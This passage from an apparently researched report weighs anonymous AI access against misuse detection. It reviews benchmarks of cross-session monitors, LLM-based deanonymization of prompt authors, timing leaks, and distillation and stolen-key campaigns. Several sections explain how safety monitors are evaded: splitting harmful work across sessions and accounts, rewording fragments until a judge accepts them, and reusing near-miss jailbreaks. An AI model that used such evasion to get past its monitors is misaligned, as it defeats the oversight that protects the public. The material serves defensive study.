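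They then tried to distinguish these requests from similar ones based on biology questions that models answer freely. Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, scored an AUC of 0.60 when classifying requests one at a time, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack. To compare this with linking sessions, the researchers created simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests each. They stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model assess them together.

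| Model | One request at a time | A user's most suspicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, after training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Linking helped the larger model much more, probably because it was better at finding a pattern across requests. Even then, harmless filler among a misuser's requests led to many more false alarms. Each history was a random sample of requests, without the habits and projects that make a real person's sessions depend on one another, so real histories might be harder to judge.

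In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit from linking. They modelled 25,400 request fragments on 24 real cyber campaigns and mixed the resulting agent activity with benign sessions. A judge that reads one prompt at a time does little better than chance on these fragments. But the researchers had rewritten the fragments until such a judge accepted them, so its failure was built into the test. The judge had rejected about 40 percent of the fragments before they were rewritten.

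The detectors in FragBench work on a graph. Each point is one step by an AI agent, such as opening a file, and lines connect steps that belong to the same session, mention the same file or web address, or contain nearly the same text. Seven detectors reached F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of misuse that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

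A provider should expect lower scores on real traffic. The researchers rewrote the fragments to evade the single-prompt judge but not to evade the graph detectors. A Claude model also generated all the benign sessions, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that these may differ from the attacks in ways they did not measure. Misuse was also far more common in the test than in real traffic. On the campaign with the least data, the best overall detector had an accuracy of 95 percent but an F1 of only 0.06. It wrongly flagged about one benign step in 20, and these false alarms far outnumbered the few correct ones.

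The graph's lines do not depend on the user's name or account. FragBench is therefore evidence that linking sessions helps detect misuse, but not that the links have to come from an account.

Giving a detector more linked text does not always improve detection. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes CSTM-Bench, a set of 26 attacks and 28 benign cases that each run over many sessions. Half of the benign cases resemble attacks. Azarafrooz used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the detector in three ways: judging each session alone, reading the full log of all sessions, and reading a memory of at most 50 fragments that a ranking program had selected. For a harder version of the test, a stronger Claude model reworded the sessions that the single-session judge had flagged.

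| What the detector read | Attacks caught, easier set | Attacks caught, harder set | False alarms, ordinary cases | False alarms, cases resembling attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A memory of 50 fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

On the harder set, the model reading the full log lost nearly half its detections, even though the log never filled more than 15 percent of its context window. It caught five of the 12 attacks that the single-session judge missed, but missed six that the single-session judge caught. Ordinary sessions seem to have obscured the suspicious ones. A provider may therefore gain little by storing every session and giving them all to a capable model.

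The selective memory caught the most attacks on the harder set and raised the fewest false alarms. This suggests that linking sessions can reduce false accusations as well as help detect misuse. But the test is too small to rank the methods with confidence. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate is 54 to 86 percent for 19 catches out of 26, and 35 to 71 percent for 14.

### Grouping requests by content

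Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses and CSTM-Bench both give the detector a ready-made set of sessions to consider together. A provider of anonymous access would have to find such sets itself. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this for cyber attacks spread over several accounts. It handles each new request in four steps:

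1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores them for suspicion from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters of similar conversations. It adds the conversation to the closest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
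4. If the request looks suspicious in itself, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the request.

If *e* is the new embedding and *c_j* is the centre of cluster *j*, the monitor picks the cluster with the largest inner product ⟨*e*, *c_j*⟩, a measure of similarity. If that product is below a threshold, it starts a new cluster instead. To decide whether a cluster needs review, it adds up the cluster's highest suspicion scores. If the threshold for review is 2, five conversations that score 0.5 each would trigger a review because they total 2.5, even though none looks alarming alone. Adding the scores roughly reproduces the earlier calculation, because adding the logarithms of odds is the same as multiplying the odds.

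Comparing a request with a limited number of clusters is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99 percent of requests, so it can refuse a request before the model answers it. Anthropic's Clio analyses conversations after they take place.

The researchers hid simulated attacks among records of coding agents and web chats, with 10 or 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. They compared their monitor with one that judges each conversation alone, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge in both.

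| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0 percent | 2.72 percent |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1 to 87.2 percent | 2.35 to 3.09 percent |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55 percent | 1.47 percent |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8 percent | 1.47 percent |

The monitor also detected attacks about 30 percent earlier. With 100 benign conversations per harmful one, a measure of the slowest detections fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. At that setting, it detected 85 percent of attacks and refused something in 4.3 percent of benign conversations, while the single-conversation monitor had to refuse something in 9 percent to detect as many attacks.

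These results support both sides. Linking sessions improved detection at every setting, but the monitor without linking still detected more than half of the attacks, even though the researchers had designed each conversation to look harmless on its own. However, an attack counts as detected if the monitor refuses any one of its requests, even if the attacker goes on to complete the rest.

The monitor's advantage shrinks as benign traffic grows, according to the paper, and real services have far more than 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1.47 percent wrongly flags about 400 benign conversations. If only one conversation in a million were harmful, it would wrongly flag about 14,700 for each harmful one. A provider would need a much stricter threshold, which would catch fewer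 attacks, though nobody knows how many fewer.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and clusters, and made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They found that related requests sometimes landed in different clusters, and that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. To their surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Attackers tended to reuse variants of a jailbreak that had nearly worked, and the monitor recognised them even under a new user ID.

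### What would remain without account labels

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues did not run their monitor without account labels, so its performance on anonymous traffic can only be inferred from its design. It would probably keep most of its signal. The embeddings and clusters depend only on content. The model that reviews a cluster receives a session number with each excerpt, not an account name, and is instructed to give more weight to evidence that recurs in several sessions than to repetition within one. An anonymous service that uses one key per session could still number its sessions. The simulated attacks also used different accounts for different parts of the work, so account names would have done little to connect those parts.

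Anonymity would make the clusters harder to interpret. Ten similar sessions could come from one developer retrying a bug fix, ten strangers with the same homework, or one attacker. A provider can often tell these apart using accounts, but a reviewer who has only the text may mistake the developer's attempts for coordination. Without accounts, the provider also couldn't link an attacker's sessions in a suspicious cluster to the attacker's unrelated work. A search for similar content would probably not have connected the Russian drone programmers' one suspicious account to the eight they used for ordinary work.

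Sun and colleagues prove that better analysis of the text cannot fully solve this problem. A provider might receive three requests from three sessions it cannot link. They could come from one misuser who combines the answers, or from three unrelated users who sent one each. If the text, timing and everything else the provider can see are identical, any monitor must treat both cases the same way. It can stop the misuser only by also blocking at least one of the unrelated users.

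They also calculate the cost for an ideal monitor that knows exactly what each request could contribute to a harmful task. Suppose that innocent and harmful requests are otherwise indistinguishable and that the attacker has one try at each. If the monitor blocks *B* innocent requests, the attacker's chance of success on the least protected task is at least

1 − *B* ÷ *D*

where *D* is the number of innocent requests the monitor would have to block to stop every task. The researchers built 91 harmful programming tasks and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code, which made *D* equal to 1,998. Stopping every task would therefore mean blocking 17.5 percent of the innocent requests. If the provider accepts blocking only 1 percent of them, or about 114, the attacker still succeeds about 94 percent of the time.

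Sun and colleagues also tested ten practical policies, including a version of the clustering monitor adapted to their setting. They allowed each policy to block at most 1 percent of the innocent requests for the same code and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many innocent requests.

The two tests used different background traffic, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the clustering monitor's earlier success. In the earlier test, most benign conversations were about other things, so the attacks stood out. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose innocent people who wanted exactly what the attacker wanted. Real traffic lies somewhere between the two, depending on the subject. Grouping by content should work well where few innocent people make requests like the attacker's, and badly where many do.

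The proof also shows a benefit of accounts that doesn't depend on searching anyone's history for suspicious patterns. If innocent users return under identities the provider recognises, and attackers keep arriving under new ones, the provider can be strict with newcomers with little burden on everyone else. A provider loses this option in a fully unlinkable service because every user appears new each time.

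However, the benefit disappears if attackers can freely obtain new identities, retry, and learn from each refusal, so accounts help only as far as new ones are hard to get. Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities reliably, imposing a cost for each new one, or controlling how people use the answers. Imposing a cost need not reveal anyone's name, so some versions of that remedy could be compatible with anonymity.

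### Blocking early and investigating later

A monitor can detect misuse too late to prevent it. Pramod and colleagues give an example in which an AI agent sends a phishing email at message 25 of a conversation and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, while a flag at message 71 would come after the theft. The researchers therefore give a monitor credit only if its first flag falls between the first harmful act and the completion of the attack. All 17 monitors, including those with a high AUC, did poorly by this measure when a user had spread the harm over a conversation.

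Linked evidence also often comes too late. In the earlier calculation, misuse becomes more likely than not only at the 13th linked session. After five sessions the odds are still 243 in a million, so a misuser who needs only five answers will have them long before the provider has grounds for a ban. Stopping misuse early therefore depends heavily on single-session safeguards. Monitors that can refuse a request as soon as a suspicious cluster forms also help, and both can work on anonymous queries.

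Investigators who start after the harm is done can still warn victims, identify the attacker and prevent the next attack. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it had identified by combining evidence from separate sessions. Once investigators have confirmed one harmful session, they can find every other session from the same account, including those that a text search would miss.

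### Biology, cyber attacks and influence operations

The need for linking also depends on the kind of misuse. Most of the published tests cover cyber attacks. Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses is the only one that focuses on biology, and none covers influence operations, so part of this comparison is inferred from cases that providers have described.

| | Biology | Cyber attacks | Influence operations |
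|---|---|---|---|
| What one session can show | A request for a known dangerous method | Malware, or commands run on a victim's systems | Little, unless the user reveals the purpose |
| What linking adds | The direction of a long project | The connections between steps, and the range of targets | The coordination itself |
| Whether content could replace accounts | Poorly, because many scientists ask similar questions | Partly, if the attack stands out from ordinary work | Often for finding a campaign, less for proving who runs it |
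| Most urgent need | Early blocking | Early blocking and investigation | Investigation |

Biology is difficult for both sides. Early refusal matters most, but classifiers that judged one request at a time did badly when researchers spread biology questions over several requests. The best result with linked requests was an AUC of 0.86, on simulated users. Linking also can't show what a scientist intends, as in Anthropic's biological cases.

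There is direct evidence that linking sessions helps detect cyber attacks, and that the content of sessions can provide some of the links. In the clustering tests, the share of attacks detected rose by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points, a worthwhile but limited improvement. Attackers may also reuse servers, file names and tools, which a provider can match without an account. If they vary all of these, the account matters more for linking their sessions, unless they also change accounts.

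Detecting influence operations depends most on linking sessions, as the campaign about electricity prices showed, but the first links can come from matching text instead of accounts. Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) describes a large cluster of conversations from many accounts that all used the same complex prompt to produce sexually explicit role-play. Investigators then examined the accounts behind this pattern and concluded that they were coordinated. Strangers who had copied a popular prompt from a web forum would have looked much the same from the text alone.

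## Whether the text of a prompt gives its author away

Unlinkable inference leaves the text of prompts readable, and the same text that lets a provider group similar requests can also point to their author. If the text identifies the author nearly as well as a login does, anonymous access protects people less than one would expect from its cryptography. Safety teams would also lose less, because they could use the text to link some of the requests that came from the same person.

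### Matching anonymous chats to named ones

PromptAnonBench, the benchmark Pham and colleagues built to measure this risk, contains more than 175,000 conversations from over 25,000 users. Nearly all come from WildChat, a collection of general chats, and about 4,000 from SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' sessions with AI coding agents.

The test assumes an "honest-but-curious" provider, which answers every query properly but tries to work out who sent it. It also assumes a trustworthy relay that removes all the metadata. Some of the relay's users are strangers to the provider, so the provider must decide whether it knows the author before it can name anyone.

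The researchers sorted the conversations by date, treated the newest quarter as anonymous, and gave the provider some or all of the older ones with identities attached. This simulates every user switching to an anonymous service on the same day. A Google model turned each conversation into an embedding. In the simplest attack, the provider finds the named conversation with the closest embedding and guesses that the same person wrote both. If the match is too weak, the provider treats the author as a stranger.

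A looser threshold traces more known users but also wrongly matches more strangers. The results below use thresholds that wrongly match at most 10 percent of strangers.

| | Coding sessions | General chats |
|---|---|---|
| Known users to trace | About 30 | About 500 to 1,500 |
| Median length of a conversation | 58 words | 45 words |
| Average conversations per user | 27 | 7 |
| Known users traced at least once | 50 to 75 percent | Up to about 10 percent |
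| The same, by random guessing | At most 5 percent | At most 1 percent |

The coding figure comes from so few people that one more or one fewer would change it by about three percentage points. Programmers are probably easier to trace because they return to the same project for weeks. The researchers had removed user names, project names, file paths and web addresses, but the work was still recognisable.

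Real prompts could be easier to trace than these, because most names and contact details had already been removed from both collections. But a large provider would have to pick the author from hundreds of millions of customers instead of 25,000, which makes a correct match harder.

### One match is enough to count

Pham and colleagues count a user as traced if the provider correctly matches any one of that user's conversations. Suppose the provider has a 5 percent chance of matching each conversation, independently of the others. It would trace 30 percent of people with 7 conversations (1 − 0.95⁷) and 75 percent of people with 27 (1 − 0.95²⁷). A provider can therefore trace a high share of users while matching few of their conversations, and part of the gap between programmers and other users may come from how much each group wrote.

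The researchers count false matches the same way. If a stranger has 7 conversations, a 10 percent chance of at least one false match corresponds to a chance of about 1.5 percent per conversation.

Matching a prompt to its author does less damage in an unlinkable service than under an alias, because it exposes one session instead of a whole account. A participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal argued that even if content and timing link 80 percent of someone's requests, the other 20 percent, perhaps on a different subject, stay anonymous.

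The provider can try to extend a match by grouping anonymous conversations that seem to share an author. Pham and colleagues score these groups with two measures. For a given conversation, precision is the share of its group that the same person wrote, and recall is the share of that person's conversations that are in the group. Suppose someone wrote four conversations, and the provider groups three of them with three conversations by other people. For each of those three, precision is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 and recall is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The F score, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 ÷ (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6.

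The best methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on coding sessions and 0.4 to 0.5 on general chats, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for crude baselines such as random groups. The text therefore carries some information about authorship, but in the example half the group belongs to other people.

When the researchers withheld the most recent named conversations, the provider traced fewer users, though still far more than by guessing. Adding older conversations to recent ones didn't reliably help and sometimes hurt, because it brought in more candidates. Someone who moves entirely to an anonymous service therefore probably becomes harder to trace over time, unlike someone who keeps giving the provider new conversations to compare by also using a named account. If the man with 100 medical questions asked the first ten under his own name, the other 90 would resemble them.

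### Naming a stranger from the open web

PromptAnonBench can link a conversation only to someone in the provider's records, but a language model with web search may be able to identify an author who has never had an account.

Several studies tested whether text gives its author away using interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 with some identifying details redacted. In the interviews, 1,250 professionals described how they use AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the scientists who discussed published work and had an AI agent search for the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran a different agent on the same interviews. They also tried it on users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links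 from the users' profiles.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006, and ChatGPT logs in which they had masked names, email addresses and file paths. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews. Because nobody outside Anthropic has the interviewees' identities to check guesses against, they also generated 822 interviews based on public facts about real people whose names they knew.

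| Study | Material | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviews with scientists | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews with scientists | 9 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News users | 226, with 25 wrong names |
| Ko and colleagues | 40 AOL search histories | 10 |
| Ko and colleagues | 30 masked ChatGPT conversations | 1 person |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 interviews | 43 |
| Wen and Li | 822 generated interviews | 47 to 48 percent, for the best models |

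The success rates differ mainly because the samples contain different kinds of people. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages, and the generated interviews describe people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so both groups were easy to find online. The 43 matches in 1,250 interviews, or 3.4 percent, come from the least selective sample of real people. Even these people talked at length about their jobs, which few users do in a routine chatbot request, such as asking for a recipe.

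The ChatGPT logs are the most relevant to this question. Ko and colleagues chose 30 conversations with private content from 1,916 sessions, written by a group of at most 12 people. The agent combined an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and some dates to name one member of the group. But the researchers gave it all 30 conversations together, and unlinkable inference is meant to prevent a provider from assembling such a collection.

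Separating sessions should help users stay anonymous, because an agent identifies people much more often when it has more of their text. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched people's comments in one Reddit film forum to their comments in others. With the threshold set so that 90 percent of the matches were right, they identified 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

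AI models can recognise a few well-known writers from a paragraph. The journalist Kelsey Piper reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that AI can identify her from 150 words. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, the blogger jefftk (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on three short passages, including an unpublished post and an email, and all of them named him. None identified him from his college application drafts from 2003.

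Other people's attempts had mixed results. In the LessWrong discussion *claude knows who you are*, one person submitted fiction from a site that requires registration, and Claude could not name the author. In *claude doesn't know who you are*, another reports that a later Claude model failed to name the author of one article after four rounds of persuasion but succeeded with 500 words of a different one. These anecdotes suggest that style alone can identify people who have published a lot of writing, but they give little reason to expect the same for people who haven't.

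Models' confidence ratings are also a fairly good guide to whether their answers are right. Wen and Li found that for the six strongest setups with web search, 18 to 45 percent of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 percent of the names the models marked as high-confidence. Three open-weight models also named 15 to 28 percent of the people without web search, using only their training, so restrictions at the big providers would not stop this kind of identification.

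### What scrubbing leaves behind

A user can have a small model rewrite a prompt before sending it. The Open Anonymity Project's scrubber replaces names of people, employers, projects and places with numbered placeholders, and removes emoji, signatures and unusual punctuation. Pham and colleagues tested it and StyleRemix, a program they set to rewrite everything in a formal style. Neither substantially reduced the share of users traced.

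A single undisguised conversation is enough for a match. A scrubber also has to preserve the question. A prompt about an unusual bug in a particular kind of program is still about that bug after the names are removed, and embeddings mostly capture what a text is about.

Stronger rewriting removed most of the request's meaning without reliably hiding who wrote it. One method randomly replaces each word with a likely alternative, which gives a mathematical privacy guarantee, though a weak one at the setting tested. A model rated how much of the original request survived at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for the scrubber. The provider still traced roughly 40 to 50 percent of the programmers.

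The researchers also tried to mislead the embedding model. Their program adds a final message claiming that the conversation is about something unrelated, such as beekeeping. This disrupted the grouping of conversations more than any other defence but hardly changed how many users the provider traced. A provider that knew about the trick could detect these messages.

Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of their generated interviews that at least one model had solved. On the original text, 12 model setups had an average success rate of 75 percent.

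| Defence | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75 percent |
| Masking names of people, places and organisations | 62 percent |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 46 percent |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as identifying | 35 percent |
| Replacing identifying facts with false ones | 34 percent |

False facts worked best, but a patient who invents symptoms gets advice for the wrong illness. Removing identifying passages is more practical. Wen and Li trained a small open-weight model to find them by showing it which details earlier attackers had searched for, and it removed only 2.6 percent of the text. A model of that size can run on a good laptop, so users can remove these passages without first sending the prompt elsewhere. But nobody has tested it on real prompts, where the answer may depend on the identifying passage.

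### Timing, caches and refunds

Requests also leave traces outside their text. In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal, the former Hugging Face engineer listed several that a server can record:

- The number of tokens in the answer, which varies with the kind of task.
- The delay before the first token, which depends on the prompt's length and on whether the server has processed similar text recently.
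- The speed of the answer. Many servers use a small model to draft text that the large one then checks, and the share of drafts that it accepts varies by subject.
- The refund, which reveals roughly how long the answer was.

The engineer argues that a simple clustering program could use these features to link a customer's requests, much as observers match traffic entering and leaving Tor. This is plausible for customers with unusual habits, but the engineer gave no measurements of how well the program would work on real customers.

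The evidence for cache leaks is better. To save work, a server may keep its calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the second answer start sooner. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, this difference in timing revealed whether two requests shared an opening of eight tokens, with an AUC of 0.99. The developers fixed that flaw, but the engineer warns that any server with a shared cache leaks this way unless its operator prevents it.

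A provider that reads prompts can compare their openings directly, so it hardly needs the cache. Cache and timing leaks matter more to outsiders and in confidential inference, where the text is hidden from the provider. *Whisper Leak* reports that earlier researchers reconstructed answers from the sizes of encrypted packets.

The timing of a payment can also help identify a user. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that when a new user's first call comes minutes after a public deposit in Crapis and Buterin's system, an observer can guess who is calling.

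The engineer's proposal to replace refunds with fixed price classes would hide some of this. With four sizes for prompts and four for answers, every request would fall into one of 16 combinations, and all requests in a combination would look the same on the bill. Padding answers to the full size of their class would hide their length too. But a combination that few people use would still provide little anonymity, and fixed prices don't hide the text.

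Another participant disputed the engineer's estimate that going without refunds would add 20 to 40 percent to the cost. They said it would cost them about 100 times as much, because some of their requests need a budget of over five dollars while the average one costs about a cent. A request to prove a theorem can be as short as a request to translate a phrase but take much more work. The engineer's estimate therefore seems reasonable for short, predictable answers but not for open-ended research or programming. A third participant suggested telling the model to stay within a budget, which controls the cost but can cut the work short.

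### Whether a text match could justify a ban

A provider could use the same techniques for safety, by comparing a dangerous anonymous conversation with its named records and banning the account that matches. The result for general chats suggests that such bans would be unreliable, because the provider traced about 10 percent of known users and wrongly matched 10 percent of strangers.

Suppose 1,000 people send dangerous prompts through an anonymous service, and half of them also have named accounts with the provider. The provider correctly matches 50 of the 500 account holders to their accounts. It also matches 50 of the 500 people without accounts to accounts that belong to someone else, so at most half of the resulting bans fall on the right person.

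Lermen and colleagues give a general formula. Let *π* be the share of authors who are in the records, *T* the share of those whom the provider names correctly, *W* the share of those to whom it gives someone else's name, and *F* the share of strangers whom it matches to anyone. The proportion of matches that are right is

*πT* ÷ (*πT* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

If *T* and *F* are both 10 percent and *W* is zero, this reduces to *π*. If one author in ten has a named account, at most one ban in ten is correct, and any wrong names among the account holders lower that share.

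The provider could instead check every anonymous customer against a list of people it has already banned. Suppose 10,000 customers include ten such people. At the same two rates, the provider would catch one of them and flag 999 innocent customers. The benchmark counts false matches to anyone in the records, so false matches to a short list should be rarer, but nobody has published a figure. For nine flags in ten to be right, the false-match rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about one in 90,000. Innocent customers who work on the same subjects as someone on the list would be most at risk of being flagged.

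A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match to find, their method could still identify about 9 percent of those who did, with nine matches in ten correct. But they tested it on only about 5,000 people without a match, and the estimate requires that it wrongly matched none of them. Even with no errors in 5,000 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about one in 1,700, and at that rate fewer than 2 percent of the matches would be correct. The method also had hundreds of comments per person, far more than one anonymous session contains.

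A second comparison can make matches more reliable. When Lermen and colleagues linked LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at 99 percent precision, embeddings alone found 4.4 percent of the pairs. Having language models compare the closest candidates raised this to 45.1 percent. Pham and colleagues saw no improvement from a similar step in preliminary tests on chats. On present evidence, a text match could be a reason for a human reviewer to look more closely or for a provider to refuse a borderline request, but it could not justify a ban by itself.

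Matching would also work best on honest customers, who write naturally and return to the same subjects. A misuser who knows about the matching can keep dangerous work away from any named account and have a local model write the prompts. To look for that person, the provider would have to run everyone's prompts through the comparison, which would identify some of the people who chose the service for its anonymity.

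## Whether identity checks stop determined misusers

Monitoring an account helps only if the account's past activity is that of the person now using it. This was not true in two of Anthropic's cases, one where many people shared an account and another where thieves used a company's API key. Defenders of anonymous access argue that serious misusers already hide behind shared or stolen accounts, so compulsory accounts mainly expose honest people. Providers reply that false accounts still leave traces and that identity checks make them harder to get.

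### Accounts that hide their users

A reseller relay passes many customers' queries through accounts it controls, so the provider knows the accounts but not the customers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The labs were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through relays.

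Each account handled about 670 exchanges on average (16,000,000 ÷ 24,000), which an active customer could also reach in a few months. One relay ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic has since attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. It gives the number of exchanges for five of them.

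| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
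| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

These campaigns total about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February figure, though some of the increase may come from better detection. The other two labs, SenseTime and MiniMax, show how far the trade has developed. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax ran its own relay through a shell company that did not disclose its connection to MiniMax.

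Some of the people behind these accounts didn't know they were using Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers, including an IT operator working with data from a Russian government agency tied to the defence ministry. An identity check at Anthropic would not have identified this person, who had never tried to open an account there.

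Other misusers steal access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) uses the name "LLMJacking" for the theft of companies' access to AI models. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some criminals specialise in breaking in and others in reselling the stolen access. Victims have included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies. Some lost more than $100,000 in a day.

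*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes several thefts. In the worst, a criminal used one victim's keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, running up a bill of nearly a million dollars. A victim like this may have passed every identity check its provider requires, in which case the thief benefits from its good standing.

These disclosures show that false and stolen accounts are available in bulk, but not what share of dangerous users rely on them. Training a rival model takes millions of exchanges, so distillers need many accounts, whereas someone who wants a few dangerous answers needs only one. However, Anthropic says that Chinese relays also appeared in many of its other cases, including the fake dating apps. In Tumbler Ridge, by contrast, OpenAI needed only the attacker's name to find her second account.

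### What false accounts still reveal

Anthropic identified the labs even though they used false accounts. It compared network addresses, request metadata and payment methods. Other companies that had seen the same activity confirmed some of its conclusions. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, and investigators used their metadata to trace them to particular researchers. Moonshot used several kinds of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

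Timing helped Anthropic identify MiniMax. Anthropic discovered the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and later matched the dates to the company's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

An account with a false name still links a month of requests together, which fresh anonymous tickets would not, so investigators can learn a lot from it. Defenders of accounts are right that a system full of false identities differs from an anonymous one.

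Some of the evidence would remain if users were anonymous. Distillers tend to send tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, which a provider could group by content and block. But the provider would have no shared payment card to help it trace the requests to a laboratory in Beijing or Shanghai.

Correctly identifying the organisation behind a group of accounts may not stop its traffic for long. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can ban them together. When it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another group. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so accounts linked to one relay can serve several organisations.

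### What a new identity costs

If misusers can replace banned accounts, the value of identity checks depends on how much a replacement costs. A fraudulent account that costs *c* dollars and lasts for *m* exchanges before the provider bans it adds *c* ÷ *m* dollars to the cost of each exchange.

For the February campaigns, *m* was about 670 exchanges per account. If each account had cost $5, all 24,000 would have cost $120,000, or 0.75 cents per exchange. If an identity check had raised the price to $50, the total would have been $1.2 million, or 7.5 cents per exchange. These account prices are invented. A company that trains frontier models could pay either one, but a spammer who earns a tenth of a cent from each message would lose money at both.

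Someone who needs a single account pays the extra $45 only once. Identity checks therefore deter people who need many accounts and earn little from each, but they do much less to stop someone who wants five answers about a pathogen. Providers nonetheless use biological misuse as their main argument for verifying customers' identities.

Stolen access can cost less than legitimate access. Markovic describes an underground service that sells unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google concluded that the service can profit only because it uses stolen keys, so the victims pay for the models.

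Such services also have drawbacks for their customers. This one has announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the thefts and cancelled their keys. According to Anthropic, relay operators often save their customers' conversations, and some sell them, so a misuser who wants secrecy takes a risk by sharing plans with a criminal operator.

Companies can make stolen access scarcer without checking anyone's identity. If the victim in Markovic's account had set a spending limit of $10,000 a day, the thief would have reached it after about 5,000 calls, or roughly five minutes at the average rate. A provider could similarly limit anonymous customers by requiring payment in advance.

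### Four groups of customers

Banks must verify their customers' identities, a practice known as know-your-customer (KYC). Proposals to extend KYC to AI differ in whom they cover, and a rule that makes sense for one group may be useless for another.

| Whom the check covers | When it happens | What the checker compares |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Before or during a large rental | Identity, ownership, and government lists of risky customers |
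| Organisations that use a model through an API | Before they use some models or features | Company records and a representative's ID |
| Individual chat users | After a warning sign, or before they use some features | A government ID and a live selfie |
| Applicants for dangerous capabilities | Before and during access | Identity, employer, purpose and security |

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. Cloud companies would verify these customers, keep records, and report any that matched high-risk profiles set by the US government. The government could then order a company to cut off a customer's access, which it can't do for chips that have already been exported.

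Egan and Heim would set the threshold in total operations, because a cloud company can estimate that from the chip-hours on a customer's bill without looking at the customer's data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The total is

10,000 × 8,640,000 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

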